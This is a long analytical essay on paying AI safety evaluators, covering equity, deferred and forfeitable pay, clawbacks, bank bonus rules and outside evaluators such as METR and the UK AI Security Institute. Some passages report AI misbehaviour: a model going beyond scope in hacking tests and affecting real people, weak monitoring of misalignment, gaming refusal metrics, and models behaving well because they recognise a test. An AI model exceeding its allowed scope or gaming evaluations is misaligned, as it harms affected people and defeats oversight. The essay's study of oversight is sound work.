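An engineer who moves from product work to evaluation and is paid in cash may start on the same total pay as former teammates who receive shares. If the shares double, the engineer will be much poorer than they are. Able people who foresee this may avoid the job. Carlsmith expects strong researchers who care about both safety and money to become more common as safety problems become prominent.

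A cash-only job would also tend to attract people who doubt the shares will rise or don't care much about getting rich. They may make good overseers. But a company that wants its best engineers to spend a few years testing models has to recruit people with ordinary financial ambitions too, and they can get shares everywhere else in the industry.

Carlsmith said he accepted equity partly to donate some of it, but also for security, time, help for his family, the option of having children and the ability to fund his own projects. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. This suggests another argument for equity, which is that people who are already rich can afford to resign. An evaluator who has $5 million after selling her shares and paying tax could live on 3% of it a year, or $150,000, without working. Her manager's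 threats should worry her less than they would worry someone with a mortgage and no savings.

That freedom comes from shares she has already sold, while unvested or locked-up ones still tie her to the company. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Their wealth may have made it easier to leave, or the vesting schedule may have kept them quiet until then. A high salary would also let an evaluator save, though more slowly than a successful share grant, and criticizing the company wouldn't reduce the value of her savings. The freedom to resign is therefore more a reason to pay overseers well, and to let them sell any existing shares early, than to grant them new ones.

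### Whether belief matters more than pay

Some people inside AI companies think this debate overrates money. The Anthropic employee who considered giving up all their equity reported pushing for commercially costly measures without thinking about what the equity was worth. In this employee's view, social and professional surroundings distort judgment far more, and even the choice between living in Berkeley and living in San Francisco has at least ten times the effect of equity. Another reader found it plausible that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing is more compromising than owning shares, but didn't think this justified owning them. The reader wrote that people in these jobs should refuse equity and also have a plan for resisting their colleagues' influence.

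There is some evidence that AI companies' warnings can come from belief rather than financial interest. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argued against the suspicion that AI companies invent dangers for profit. He pointed out that in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said publicly that he worked mainly on safety and hoped that competing developers would cooperate. He held these beliefs years before Anthropic existed, so his shares in the company can't have caused them.

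Alexander also argued that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Two of the three researchers known as the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning the public in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. His is only one case, but it doesn't suggest that owning an AI company makes people exaggerate the danger.

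Many people share the suspicion that Alexander was answering. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke (2026) asked what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings shortly before their expected stock-market listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her the companies seemed to want public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought talk of extinction also drew attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson said OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

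Competition gives the leading companies another possible motive for warning of risk. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are often cheaper than theirs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observed that big American companies were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models eroded their commercial advantage. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Amodei's early warnings predate this competition by many years, so competition can't explain why he is worried. It might still influence which rules his company asks for, because a sincere person can easily come to believe that the safest policy is the one that hurts competitors most.

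Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence against the idea that talk of danger is meant to impress investors. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones and makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. If warnings of extinction attracted investors, the prospectus would be an obvious place to include them. However, lawyers tend to make such documents cautious, and companies hoping for favorable regulation would warn lawmakers instead of investors.

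The leaders' fears are probably sincere, but people who are equally afraid of AI can disagree about whether to release a particular model, which is what an overseer has to decide. Carlsmith's fears, for example, didn't stop him from joining Anthropic. Before Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic, he wrote in the comments on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He expected almost everything he advocated to either lower the value of the shares he was exposed to through his wife or have no effect on it, though he didn't expect everyone to find that reassuring.

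Karnofsky has also said that, as head of an AI company, he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If a model might be able to seize power and might want to, he would first ask what a pause would achieve. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or competitors might dismiss it and carry on. He called this an inherently difficult political judgment. A financial stake can most easily influence this kind of judgment, because an overseer can talk herself into approving a release without changing her beliefs about the danger of AI.

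Alexander's own account shows that one person's conviction may have little effect. In 2017, an adviser Amodei had hired presented OpenAI's executives with a plan for avoiding an arms race. The adviser later recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. According to Alexander, Amodei led a faction that put safety first, and it usually lost to Brockman's.

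### Shares promised to charity

Overseers who give their shares away may seem to have the standing of an owner without the prospect of getting rich. The most prominent example is the promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy. Dario Amodei discussed it in a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, and the company repeated it in its prospectus. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that his reasons had to do with inequality. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

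The pledge has obvious weaknesses as a safeguard for the founders' judgment. The prospectus calls the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *‘Voluntary, revocable’*). The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and a lock-up restricts their sales for up to a year after the listing. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, about 2% of the 245 million listed under his name, into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charities until the donor recommends where to send it. Lichtenberg noted that Amodei no longer owns those shares but still votes them.

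A binding promise might not help much either. If the share price fell 4%, a founder would lose about $800 million on paper, of which $640 million is promised to charity. If he doesn't care about the charities, the pledge reduces his stake in the share price by 80%. If he values a dollar for them half as much as a dollar for himself, the fall feels like a loss of $480 million. If he values both equally, the pledge doesn't reduce his stake at all. The founders who care most about the causes are the most likely to keep a revocable promise, but making one reduces their stake the least.

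The pledged 80% may even influence the founders more than the rest. Another billion would barely change the life of someone who has $4 billion, but a charity that fights disease can keep putting more money to good use for a long time. A founder who wants to help humanity also has every reason to consider the people a dangerous model might hurt. But that risk is vague and the money for charity is concrete, so the founder may be tempted to decide that the good works matter more.

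Many other people at Anthropic face a milder version of the same temptation. According to Canelakes, about half the staff take part in the company's matched-donation program. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. At about $95 a share, the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth an estimated $156 billion. All of it is in stock, so each one-dollar fall in the share price leaves about $1.6 billion less for the causes the money is meant for. The founders' pledges, which the estimate excludes, would lose about another $1.35 billion.

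Anthropic's board may also add another 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% increase in value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. The first increase would come at about $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth roughly $45 billion. An employee who cares about the fund's work would have a charitable reason to want the price to reach that level, much as an executive has a financial reason to want to reach a bonus target.

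Defenders of equity can reply that this money may do a lot of good. Carlsmith guessed that people who share his altruistic aims should be glad, on balance, that some of Anthropic's leaders and safety staff didn't refuse their shares, though he said it would depend on how much they gave and to whom. But some of the money may go to organizations that would otherwise criticize the company. *ea as a moloch nobody chose* describes wealth from AI companies flowing back to organizations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. A research group that hopes for a donation from Anthropic's staff may hesitate to publish a harsh report on Anthropic's next model, even if nobody in the group owns a share.

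## The case for deferring pay and tying it to safety

Neither cash pay nor shares give an overseer much financial reason to look for faults that would mainly hurt the public. A third position is that companies should still put part of an overseer's pay at risk, but by deferring it and canceling it if she carelessly approves a dangerous system. If the sum were large enough, she would expect to lose more by approving such a system than by stopping it.

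### How much an overseer must stand to lose

The idea comes from economists' work on corruption. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed two ways to keep law enforcers from taking bribes. One is to let enforcers share in the compensation that victims claim, which resembles paying evaluators a bounty for faults. The other is to monitor enforcers and pay them so well that an honest officer has a job worth keeping. In one version of the second approach, a new officer pays an entrance fee, earns interest on it as extra salary and gets it back as a pension, unless the employer has dismissed the officer for misconduct. Deferred pay creates the same incentive without asking a recruit for money at the start. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, applied similar reasoning to the pensions of American police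 officers.

Let *g* be what an overseer gains by being lax, *D* the deferred sum she could forfeit and *p* the chance that the company discovers her laxity before it pays her. If she is lax, she gains *g* and expects to lose *pD*. The threat deters her when

*pD* ≥ *g*, or *D* ≥ *g*/*p*

For the evaluator who would lose $120,000 on her shares by reporting a fault, *g* is $120,000. If *p* is 10%, she must have at least $1.2 million to forfeit. The company wouldn't have to pay anything extra, because she already holds $3 million in shares and could agree to make two-fifths of them forfeitable. Giving her extra shares to forfeit would work less well, because a 4% fall in the share price would then cost her more than $120,000. The extra shares would have to be worth $2 million to make up for this, while a fixed sum of cash would only have to be $1.2 million.

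The condition also assumes that she cares only about money. If an honest report is worth $100,000 to her for other reasons, as in the earlier example, the threat of forfeiture has to make up only the remaining $20,000, so $200,000 of deferred pay would be enough. Forfeiture may therefore work best on people who are already almost willing to speak up.

Delay weakens the threat in two ways. The evaluator benefits from laxity now but would lose the deferred pay years later, so she may discount the loss. Some harm also appears only after the company has paid her. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2025), which supervises British banks, reported in *PS21/25* that 70% of the bad outcomes of the banks' risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. The table applies the four-year figure to the evaluator, supposing a 10% chance that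 anyone ever discovers her laxity.

| Assumption | Deferred pay needed |
|---|---|
| Every discovery comes before payout, and she doesn't discount | $1.2 million |
| She discounts money by 10% a year for four years | $1.76 million |
| Only 70% of discoveries come before payout | $1.71 million |
| Both | $2.51 million |

A company can offset the discounting of deferred pay by paying interest on it, as British banks are allowed to. But interest won't help with an evaluator who expects AI to upend the economy within four years and cares little about money due after that.

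Rare disasters are the hardest to deter, because if only an accident would reveal that the evaluator was wrong, *p* can't be higher than the chance of the accident. In the earlier example of a $1.5 trillion company, the public should prefer a delay when that chance is above 0.8%. To make the evaluator apply the same standard, the company would have to put $13.5 million of her pay at risk, even after counting the half of her shares' value that she would lose in the accident. If she held only $300,000 in shares, $1.35 million would be enough. Forfeiture thus requires putting much less pay at risk when overseers own few shares, so it complements the cash proposal more than it replaces it.

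The company could also check for careless approvals before an accident happens. Suppose independent reviewers re-examined half of all approvals and caught 80% of the careless ones in that half. Then *p* would be 40%, and $300,000 of deferred pay would deter the evaluator who holds $3 million in shares. The reviewers would judge how she reached her decision rather than how it turned out.

### Pay that fails with the company

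Inside debt, which is company debt held by the company's own managers, puts their money at risk without any investigation. Jensen and Meckling raised the possibility in 1976 of managers holding debt as well as shares. Top executives of American public companies already receive an important part of their pay as retirement benefits, which are similar to debt, according to Cambrea, Colonnello and colleagues. Companies often set no money aside for these benefits, so if a company goes bankrupt, its executives have to claim what they are owed alongside its other creditors.

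Suppose a company is worth $100 million and owes lenders $80 million, which leaves shares worth $20 million. A risky project has an even chance of raising the company's value to $140 million or cutting it to $40 million. On average, the project lowers the company's value by $10 million but raises the value of the shares to $30 million, because they would be worth either $60 million or nothing. A manager with 1% of the shares expects to gain $100,000 from the project. If the company also owes her 1% of the $80 million, she expects to lose $100,000 overall and should turn the project down.

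A simpler scheme would pay the manager a bonus as long as the company stayed solvent. Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, argue that paying her in company debt works better because the debt's value also depends on how much is left in a bankruptcy. Once failure looks certain, the bonus gives her no reason to care whether creditors recover $40 million or $10 million. If she is owed 1% of the debt, the difference costs her $300,000. In most cases, however, they favor a higher proportion of equity than debt because equity encourages effort.

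Edmans and Liu (2010) designed their theory to protect lenders, and gave subprime lending as an example of the risk-taking they had in mind. Inside debt protects the public much less well. The accident in the $1.5 trillion example would leave the company worth $750 billion, which could probably pay its managers' pensions in full, so inside debt would give them no reason to fear the accident, however much it harmed other people.

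A worse accident could bankrupt the company and wipe out the pensions. But a manager with a $5 million pension would lose $5 million whether the damage to outsiders was $2 trillion or $20 trillion. Making the company legally liable would help up to a point, because smaller accidents could then bankrupt it, but damage beyond the company's value would still cost its managers nothing more. If a catastrophe killed most people, no company would be left to cancel anyone's pay, and money would be worth little to the survivors. No form of deferred pay can make managers fear that outcome more, so it can only punish the careless testing and ignored warnings that might lead to it.

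### Clawbacks and bankers' bonuses

American law already makes listed companies take back some executive pay, but only after accounting errors. Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, obliges stock exchanges to require a written clawback policy from every company they list. The policy applies when a company has to restate its accounts (correct figures it has already published). According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, this covers errors that were material to the earlier accounts and errors that would materially distort the current accounts if left uncorrected. The rule can therefore apply even if an error wasn't material when the company made it, as Ballard Spahr (2022), another law firm, notes.

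The company must recover any excess pay executives received over the previous three years, regardless of what caused the error. An older clawback in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies only in cases of misconduct. Under the newer rule, an executive whose $2 million bonus would have been $1.5 million under the corrected figures must return $500,000 even if she did nothing wrong.

A company with accurate accounts could release a dangerous model without triggering this rule. The rule also covers only executives, and only pay that depends on financial results or the share price. Restricted stock units that vest simply because the holder stays, like those of Dario and Daniela Amodei, probably fall outside it. The rule's advantage is that its trigger leaves little room for argument about blame. The nearest equivalent trigger in AI might be the correction of a published safety evaluation. But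 a company that took back pay after every correction would give its staff a reason to leave errors uncorrected, unless someone outside could force them to make corrections, as auditors can with accounts.

British bank rules are closer to what supporters of deferred pay want for AI. They apply to staff whose decisions can materially affect a bank's risk, and they let the bank cancel a bonus before paying it. But in October 2025, regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years, from seven for the most senior managers and five for others. ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers' Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) explains that the old wait for senior managers was effectively up to eight years, because they had to keep their deferred shares for another six to twelve months.

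The amount at risk also fell. Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, so a banker with a £1 million bonus has £468,000 deferred instead of £600,000. Senior bankers can start collecting the deferred part after one year instead of three, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). If the bank pays the £468,000 in four equal installments, only £117,000 is still at risk in the fourth year. By the regulator's figures, more than a fifth of bad outcomes are discovered in that year.

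The Prudential Regulation Authority considers the extra risk tolerable, partly because banks have other ways to punish misconduct. It expects banks to stop paying out awards to anyone under investigation, and they can also cut that person's other unpaid bonuses. A new rule also requires banks to consider reducing the pay of managers senior to that person. At an AI company, such a rule could apply to an executive who overruled an evaluator's warning.

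The regulators shortened the deferral periods partly to bring British rules closer to those of other countries and help banks compete for staff. They also let banks apply the shorter periods to bonuses awarded in earlier years but not yet paid. An AI company that had adopted deferral voluntarily could shorten it more easily than a bank could, perhaps when a rival offered evaluators shares that vested every quarter.

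An AI company that copied bank rules would also have to change them so that the deferred part of an evaluator's bonus is paid in cash. At least half of a British banker's bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, and the regulator considers it good practice to put more of these in the deferred part.

### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft, which builds AI systems and sells access to other companies' models, ties part of its executives' bonuses to security. In its 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, Microsoft said it had changed the bonus measures to emphasize its Secure Future Initiative, a multiyear program to strengthen its defenses against cyberattacks. Fintool's *Judson Althoff*, a profile of one of Microsoft's top executives, gives the formula for the year to June 2025. Half of the cash bonus depended on revenue and operating income, and the other half on goals in three categories: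 security; product, customers and stakeholders; and culture.

Althoff received 117% of target for the financial half and 156.67% for the operational half. Microsoft's board gave its chief executive, Satya Nadella, 151.67% for the operational half. These scores combine the three categories, so strong product results could make up for weak security results.

Security also accounts for little of Nadella's pay. Windows Central reported that he received $96.5 million that year, including about $84 million in stock and a $9.5 million cash bonus. If the financial half of the bonus paid him the same percentage as Althoff, and security counted for a third of the operational half, then security earned him about $1.8 million, less than 2% of his pay. A fall of about 2% in the value of his stock award would have cost him as much.

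For the following year, Microsoft asked shareholders to approve $90.6 million for Nadella, about 6% less. A 5% fall in revenue from Xbox content had reduced his cash bonus, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*.

Microsoft's clawback policy goes further than the law requires by covering misconduct as well as restatements. But the company lists having no special executive pensions among its good practices, although such pensions are the most common form of inside debt. Cybersecurity also differs from the safety of an AI model, since a company can protect its customers' data perfectly and still release a model that helps people build weapons.

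### What a safety target leaves out

An AI company could write a more exact formula than Microsoft's and pay bonuses for the number of safety tests completed or the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Holmström and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), explain how this can backfire. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides her time between two equally tiring tasks, and her employer can measure her work on only one of them. She likes the work enough to do a reasonable amount of both on a fixed salary.

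If an employer pays an employee $50 for each hour's output on a task it can measure, she will spend all her hours on that task. She would divide her time only if another hour on either task earned her the same amount, and the employer can't pay for output it can't measure. She will therefore keep doing both tasks only if the bonus is zero. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed salary is best even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly. The best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who stops teaching anything the test leaves out.

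An evaluator with ten weeks before a release might spend five running standard tests and five looking for dangers no one has described yet. A bonus for completed tests would push her to spend all ten on the tests, and the company would learn less about the model even as its safety figures improved. Some targets could do more damage, because staff can meet a goal of no serious incidents by not recording them, and can raise a refusal rate by training the model on the test questions.

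This supports fixed pay for evaluators. Executives differ because their shares already reward them heavily for one measurable result. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer can encourage a neglected task either by rewarding it or by weakening the reward for the task that competes with it. A safety bonus big enough to rival an Anthropic founder's shares is hard to imagine, so a company could more realistically weaken the reward from shares by giving new executives smaller grants.

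Forfeiture can also bias an overseer's judgment. If a company cancels her deferred pay for approving a dangerous model but never for delaying a safe one, she has reason to delay whenever she is in doubt. Some people would welcome that caution because a disaster could harm the public, but executives who expect overseers to object to everything may start ignoring them. If reviewers checked a sample of both her approvals and her delays, she would have reason to avoid both kinds of error.

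### Equity that pays out only if AI goes well

One participant in the 2024 debate over cash pay suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that safely brought about huge improvements. Tying the payout to the world's success instead of the company's would remove one reason to race. An evaluator at OpenAI would receive just as much if Anthropic's model brought about the improvements, so stopping her own company's release need not reduce her payout.

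Requiring that AI go well adds little in the worst cases, because if AI killed everyone, ordinary shares would be worthless too. Windfall equity differs from ordinary equity only when AI has gone badly and the company is still valuable, for instance if its models made it rich while helping governments suppress their citizens. The requirement is useful in those cases, since staff with ordinary shares would profit from them. But one evaluator's verdict will rarely decide how AI turns out, so windfall equity would give her little reason to work harder. She might also want the windfall sooner, which would give her a reason to favor moving faster.

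Someone would have to decide whether AI had gone well. Outsiders could check the condition on Elon Musk's award for a colony of a million people on Mars by counting the colonists. "Safely improving the world" has no such measure, and people would disagree about when to judge it. If the board decided, it would be judging its own record. A panel of outsiders could decide instead, but if Anthropic's staff held their options and other awards in this form, the panel would be deciding whether to release about $235 billion, at the November offer price, to several thousand people with a strong reason to lobby it. The panel's independence would then need as much protection as the evaluators' does now. A narrower condition, such as five years without a specified kind of accident, would be easier to judge but would bring back the problem of unmeasured harm.

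### Losing pay for criticism

A company that can cancel an overseer's pay for a bad safety decision may also be able to cancel it for criticism. The first power protects oversight and the second destroys it, even though the contract and the sum of money may be identical. Let *q* be the chance that an honest overseer loses her deferred pay anyway, because of bad luck or because she has annoyed her managers. She does better by being honest only when

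(*p* − *q*)*D* ≥ *g*

With *p* at 10% and *g* at $120,000, a *q* of 4% raises the deferred pay she needs from $1.2 million to $2 million. If *q* reaches 10%, no sum is large enough, and above that, every extra dollar of deferred pay gives her more reason to keep quiet. A company that cancelled one critic's deferred pay could therefore make the whole scheme discourage people from speaking up, much as OpenAI's exit agreements made vested equity a reason for former staff to stay silent.

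Ordinary vesting already has this defect, because a manager who dismisses an evaluator also cancels her unvested shares. Some bank practices could have it too. A rule that freezes pay during an investigation lets a company pressure a critic by opening one. "Misconduct" is a sensible ground for a clawback when an executive has falsified test results, but a company might also apply it to an evaluator who took a suppressed warning to a regulator. Under a clause this broad, whether the three employees OpenAI fired in 2026 kept any deferred pay would depend on who won the dispute over why they were fired.

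A contract could limit the grounds for withholding deferred pay to specific failures, such as falsifying a result, skipping a required test or approving a model despite a known breach of the company's limits. It could also state that reports, public criticism and refusals to approve a release never count as such failures. An evaluator who resigned or was dismissed for any other reason would still receive her money on the original dates.

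The value of such promises depends on who interprets them. Executives who wanted to release a model should not decide whether an evaluator who opposed the release keeps her deferred pay. The company could put the money in an outside account and require the consent of people whom management can't appoint or remove before cancelling any of it. The money would then survive the company's bankruptcy, so it would no longer be inside debt. Little would be lost, because bankruptcy is a poor measure of the harm an AI company might do to others.

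## The case for overseers whom the company does not pay

An outside account can protect an evaluator's deferred pay, but her managers still decide what she works on and whether she keeps her job. People who take the strictest position conclude that no pay formula can make an employee independent, and that the people who judge an AI system should work for someone other than its developer.

An outside evaluator who is not on the company's payroll may still depend on it for fees, access to its models, future contracts or jobs, and donations funded by its shares. Banning one of these ties would not remove the others.

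An evaluator paid a fixed fee can still lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. Suppose an evaluation firm expects a client to bring it $5 million in profit over the next few years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points. The report then costs the firm an expected $1 million, more than eight times what the evaluator in the earlier example stood to lose on her shares.

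Even evaluators who take no money from a company need access to it. An evaluator who softens a criticism to keep her access can reason, perhaps correctly, that the public will be better off if she still has it next year.

### Who pays and who chooses

Outside evaluators work under different terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, relies on donations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes an organization that charges for its evaluations. Contract red-teamers also charge for their work and usually sign confidentiality agreements. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government.

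| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls publication | Shares in the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, inside Anthropic | Donors | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic can redact sensitive material | None, under Anthropic's principles |
| Apollo Research | The client | The client | Apollo, within the terms of its contracts | Staff with a financial interest stay off the evaluation |
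| Contract red-teamers | The client | The client | Usually the client | Depends on the contract |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The government, but companies decide whether to share unreleased models | The institute | Civil servants must declare shares that their work could affect |

METR's donors include foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK AI Security Institute. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses many free tokens, the units of text by which those companies charge for their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) criticizes this arrangement and counts the tokens as payment, since they are the companies' main product and those METR receives could be worth millions of dollars. But METR's staff can't use the tokens to cover their living expenses. If a company stopped supplying tokens, METR could presumably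 buy some with donors' money, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

Apollo asks its clients to pay the market rate. It refuses work whose pay depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules work well to limit the influence of the fee for a single evaluation, but they can't stop a disappointed client from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. Epoch AI, a research group that also builds tests for AI models, gets most of its money from grants and donations but accepts some from AI companies, including Google.

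Contract red-teamers usually have the least freedom to speak. METR was once in a similar position. Confidentiality agreements covered its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, and it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. A private finding can still lead the client to fix a model, but if the client ignores it, the public never finds out.

Public money makes it easier for overseers to publish bad news. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved during a test of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The report must also have been uncomfortable for the institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. The institute had no fee to lose, but it still depends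 on companies to share their models before release.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the newest arrangement. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) recounted that in September 2026 Dario Amodei promised an outside team desks, access badges and the right to publish, without editorial control, its key findings and what access it had or hadn't received. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR as the first team and stated that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A consulting firm that sells other services to an AI company, or hopes to, has more at stake than its evaluation fee.

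Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic compares the METR employees to the examiners regulators place inside banks, although a bank can't remove its examiners.

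### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work on less generous terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of its safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misaligned models with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

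Some of the reviewers' concern came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These examples made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence did. Readers of the review could learn that the examples existed but couldn't examine them.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't alter their conclusions. A veto can influence reviewers who know about it even if nobody uses it, but the published criticism is harsh enough to suggest that this veto didn't restrain them much.

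METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it stated publicly that a section of an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. An evaluator with no power to stop a release can therefore still get a company to change what it tells the public.

By November, METR had better terms and much more information, but it still could not show readers most of the important parts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

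Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Without an outsider who had read both versions, the public would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

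Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons may be sound, but Anthropic was also two weeks away from selling shares to the public when it decided what was too sensitive to publish.

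METR has been unusually open about how its need for access affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them had the right to approve the report. However, each company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its private information. A company that expects the worst findings has the most reason to withdraw, so readers can't assume that the companies that stay are typical.

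METR also contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR said that the need for good relationships with the companies partly shaped how it designed the process and made some smaller judgment calls, but it stood by its conclusions. This is direct evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company without taking its money.

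### Independence standards for evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the nearest thing to a professional code for outside evaluators. It bars the company from controlling the evaluator's organization or finances and requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compared AEF-1 with older codes in medicine and science and found large gaps.

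AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation works for the AI company or a direct competitor at the same time, but none about recent jobs or pending offers. When METR assessed Anthropic in November, one of the evaluators was discussing a job there, and METR could correctly answer no. METR disclosed the talks separately, but readers have to guess whether the prospect of a job affected the work. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats an interest as relevant if it existed at any time in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

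Evaluators can also have financial ties to a company's competitors. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a financial tie to a rival could still tempt an evaluator to be too harsh, which would also mislead the public. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't rule out the assessment. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule. They let an expert with links to a maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those links affect.

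A stronger standard could bar evaluators from owning shares in any AI developer and from taking a job with a company for a year or two after evaluating it. With the waiting period, evaluation groups would probably have to pay more to hire people who know how to test advanced models, because many of them learned to do it at AI companies and some will want to go back.

### Levies, pools and public money

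A company that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one even if donors pay for the evaluation. Governments could prevent this by requiring every large AI developer to pay into a common fund, which would assign evaluators and pay them a set rate. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar scheme. The firm that stood to lose an expected $1 million by writing a harsh report would avoid most of that loss, because the client could not withhold the next contract.

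Such a fund would not have to be expensive by the industry's standards. A budget of $200 million a year would cover 400 evaluators at $500,000 each, including equipment and overhead. This budget is about 0.2% of what investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November. According to Gyges, METR has about 35 employees.

If the levy were a percentage of revenue, however, the fund would grow when AI companies sold more, which would give its managers a mild reason to want the industry to grow. A fee for each model would give them a reason to want more models. A budget fixed by law for several years would avoid both problems. The companies could also regain much of the influence the levy was meant to remove if they appointed the fund's managers.

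American drug companies have paid for part of their own regulation since 1992. They pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply to sell a new drug, and the agency normally keeps the money whether or not it approves the drug. The fees paid for many more reviewers and greatly sped up decisions. Reviewers generally can't own shares in drug companies.

The fees also gave the industry a say in how the agency works. Congress must renew the program every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The finding suggests that an industry can influence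 its regulator through the pace of the work, even when no payment depends on a verdict. An AI evaluator facing a similar deadline might have to rule on a model before working out whether the model behaved well only because it recognized the test.

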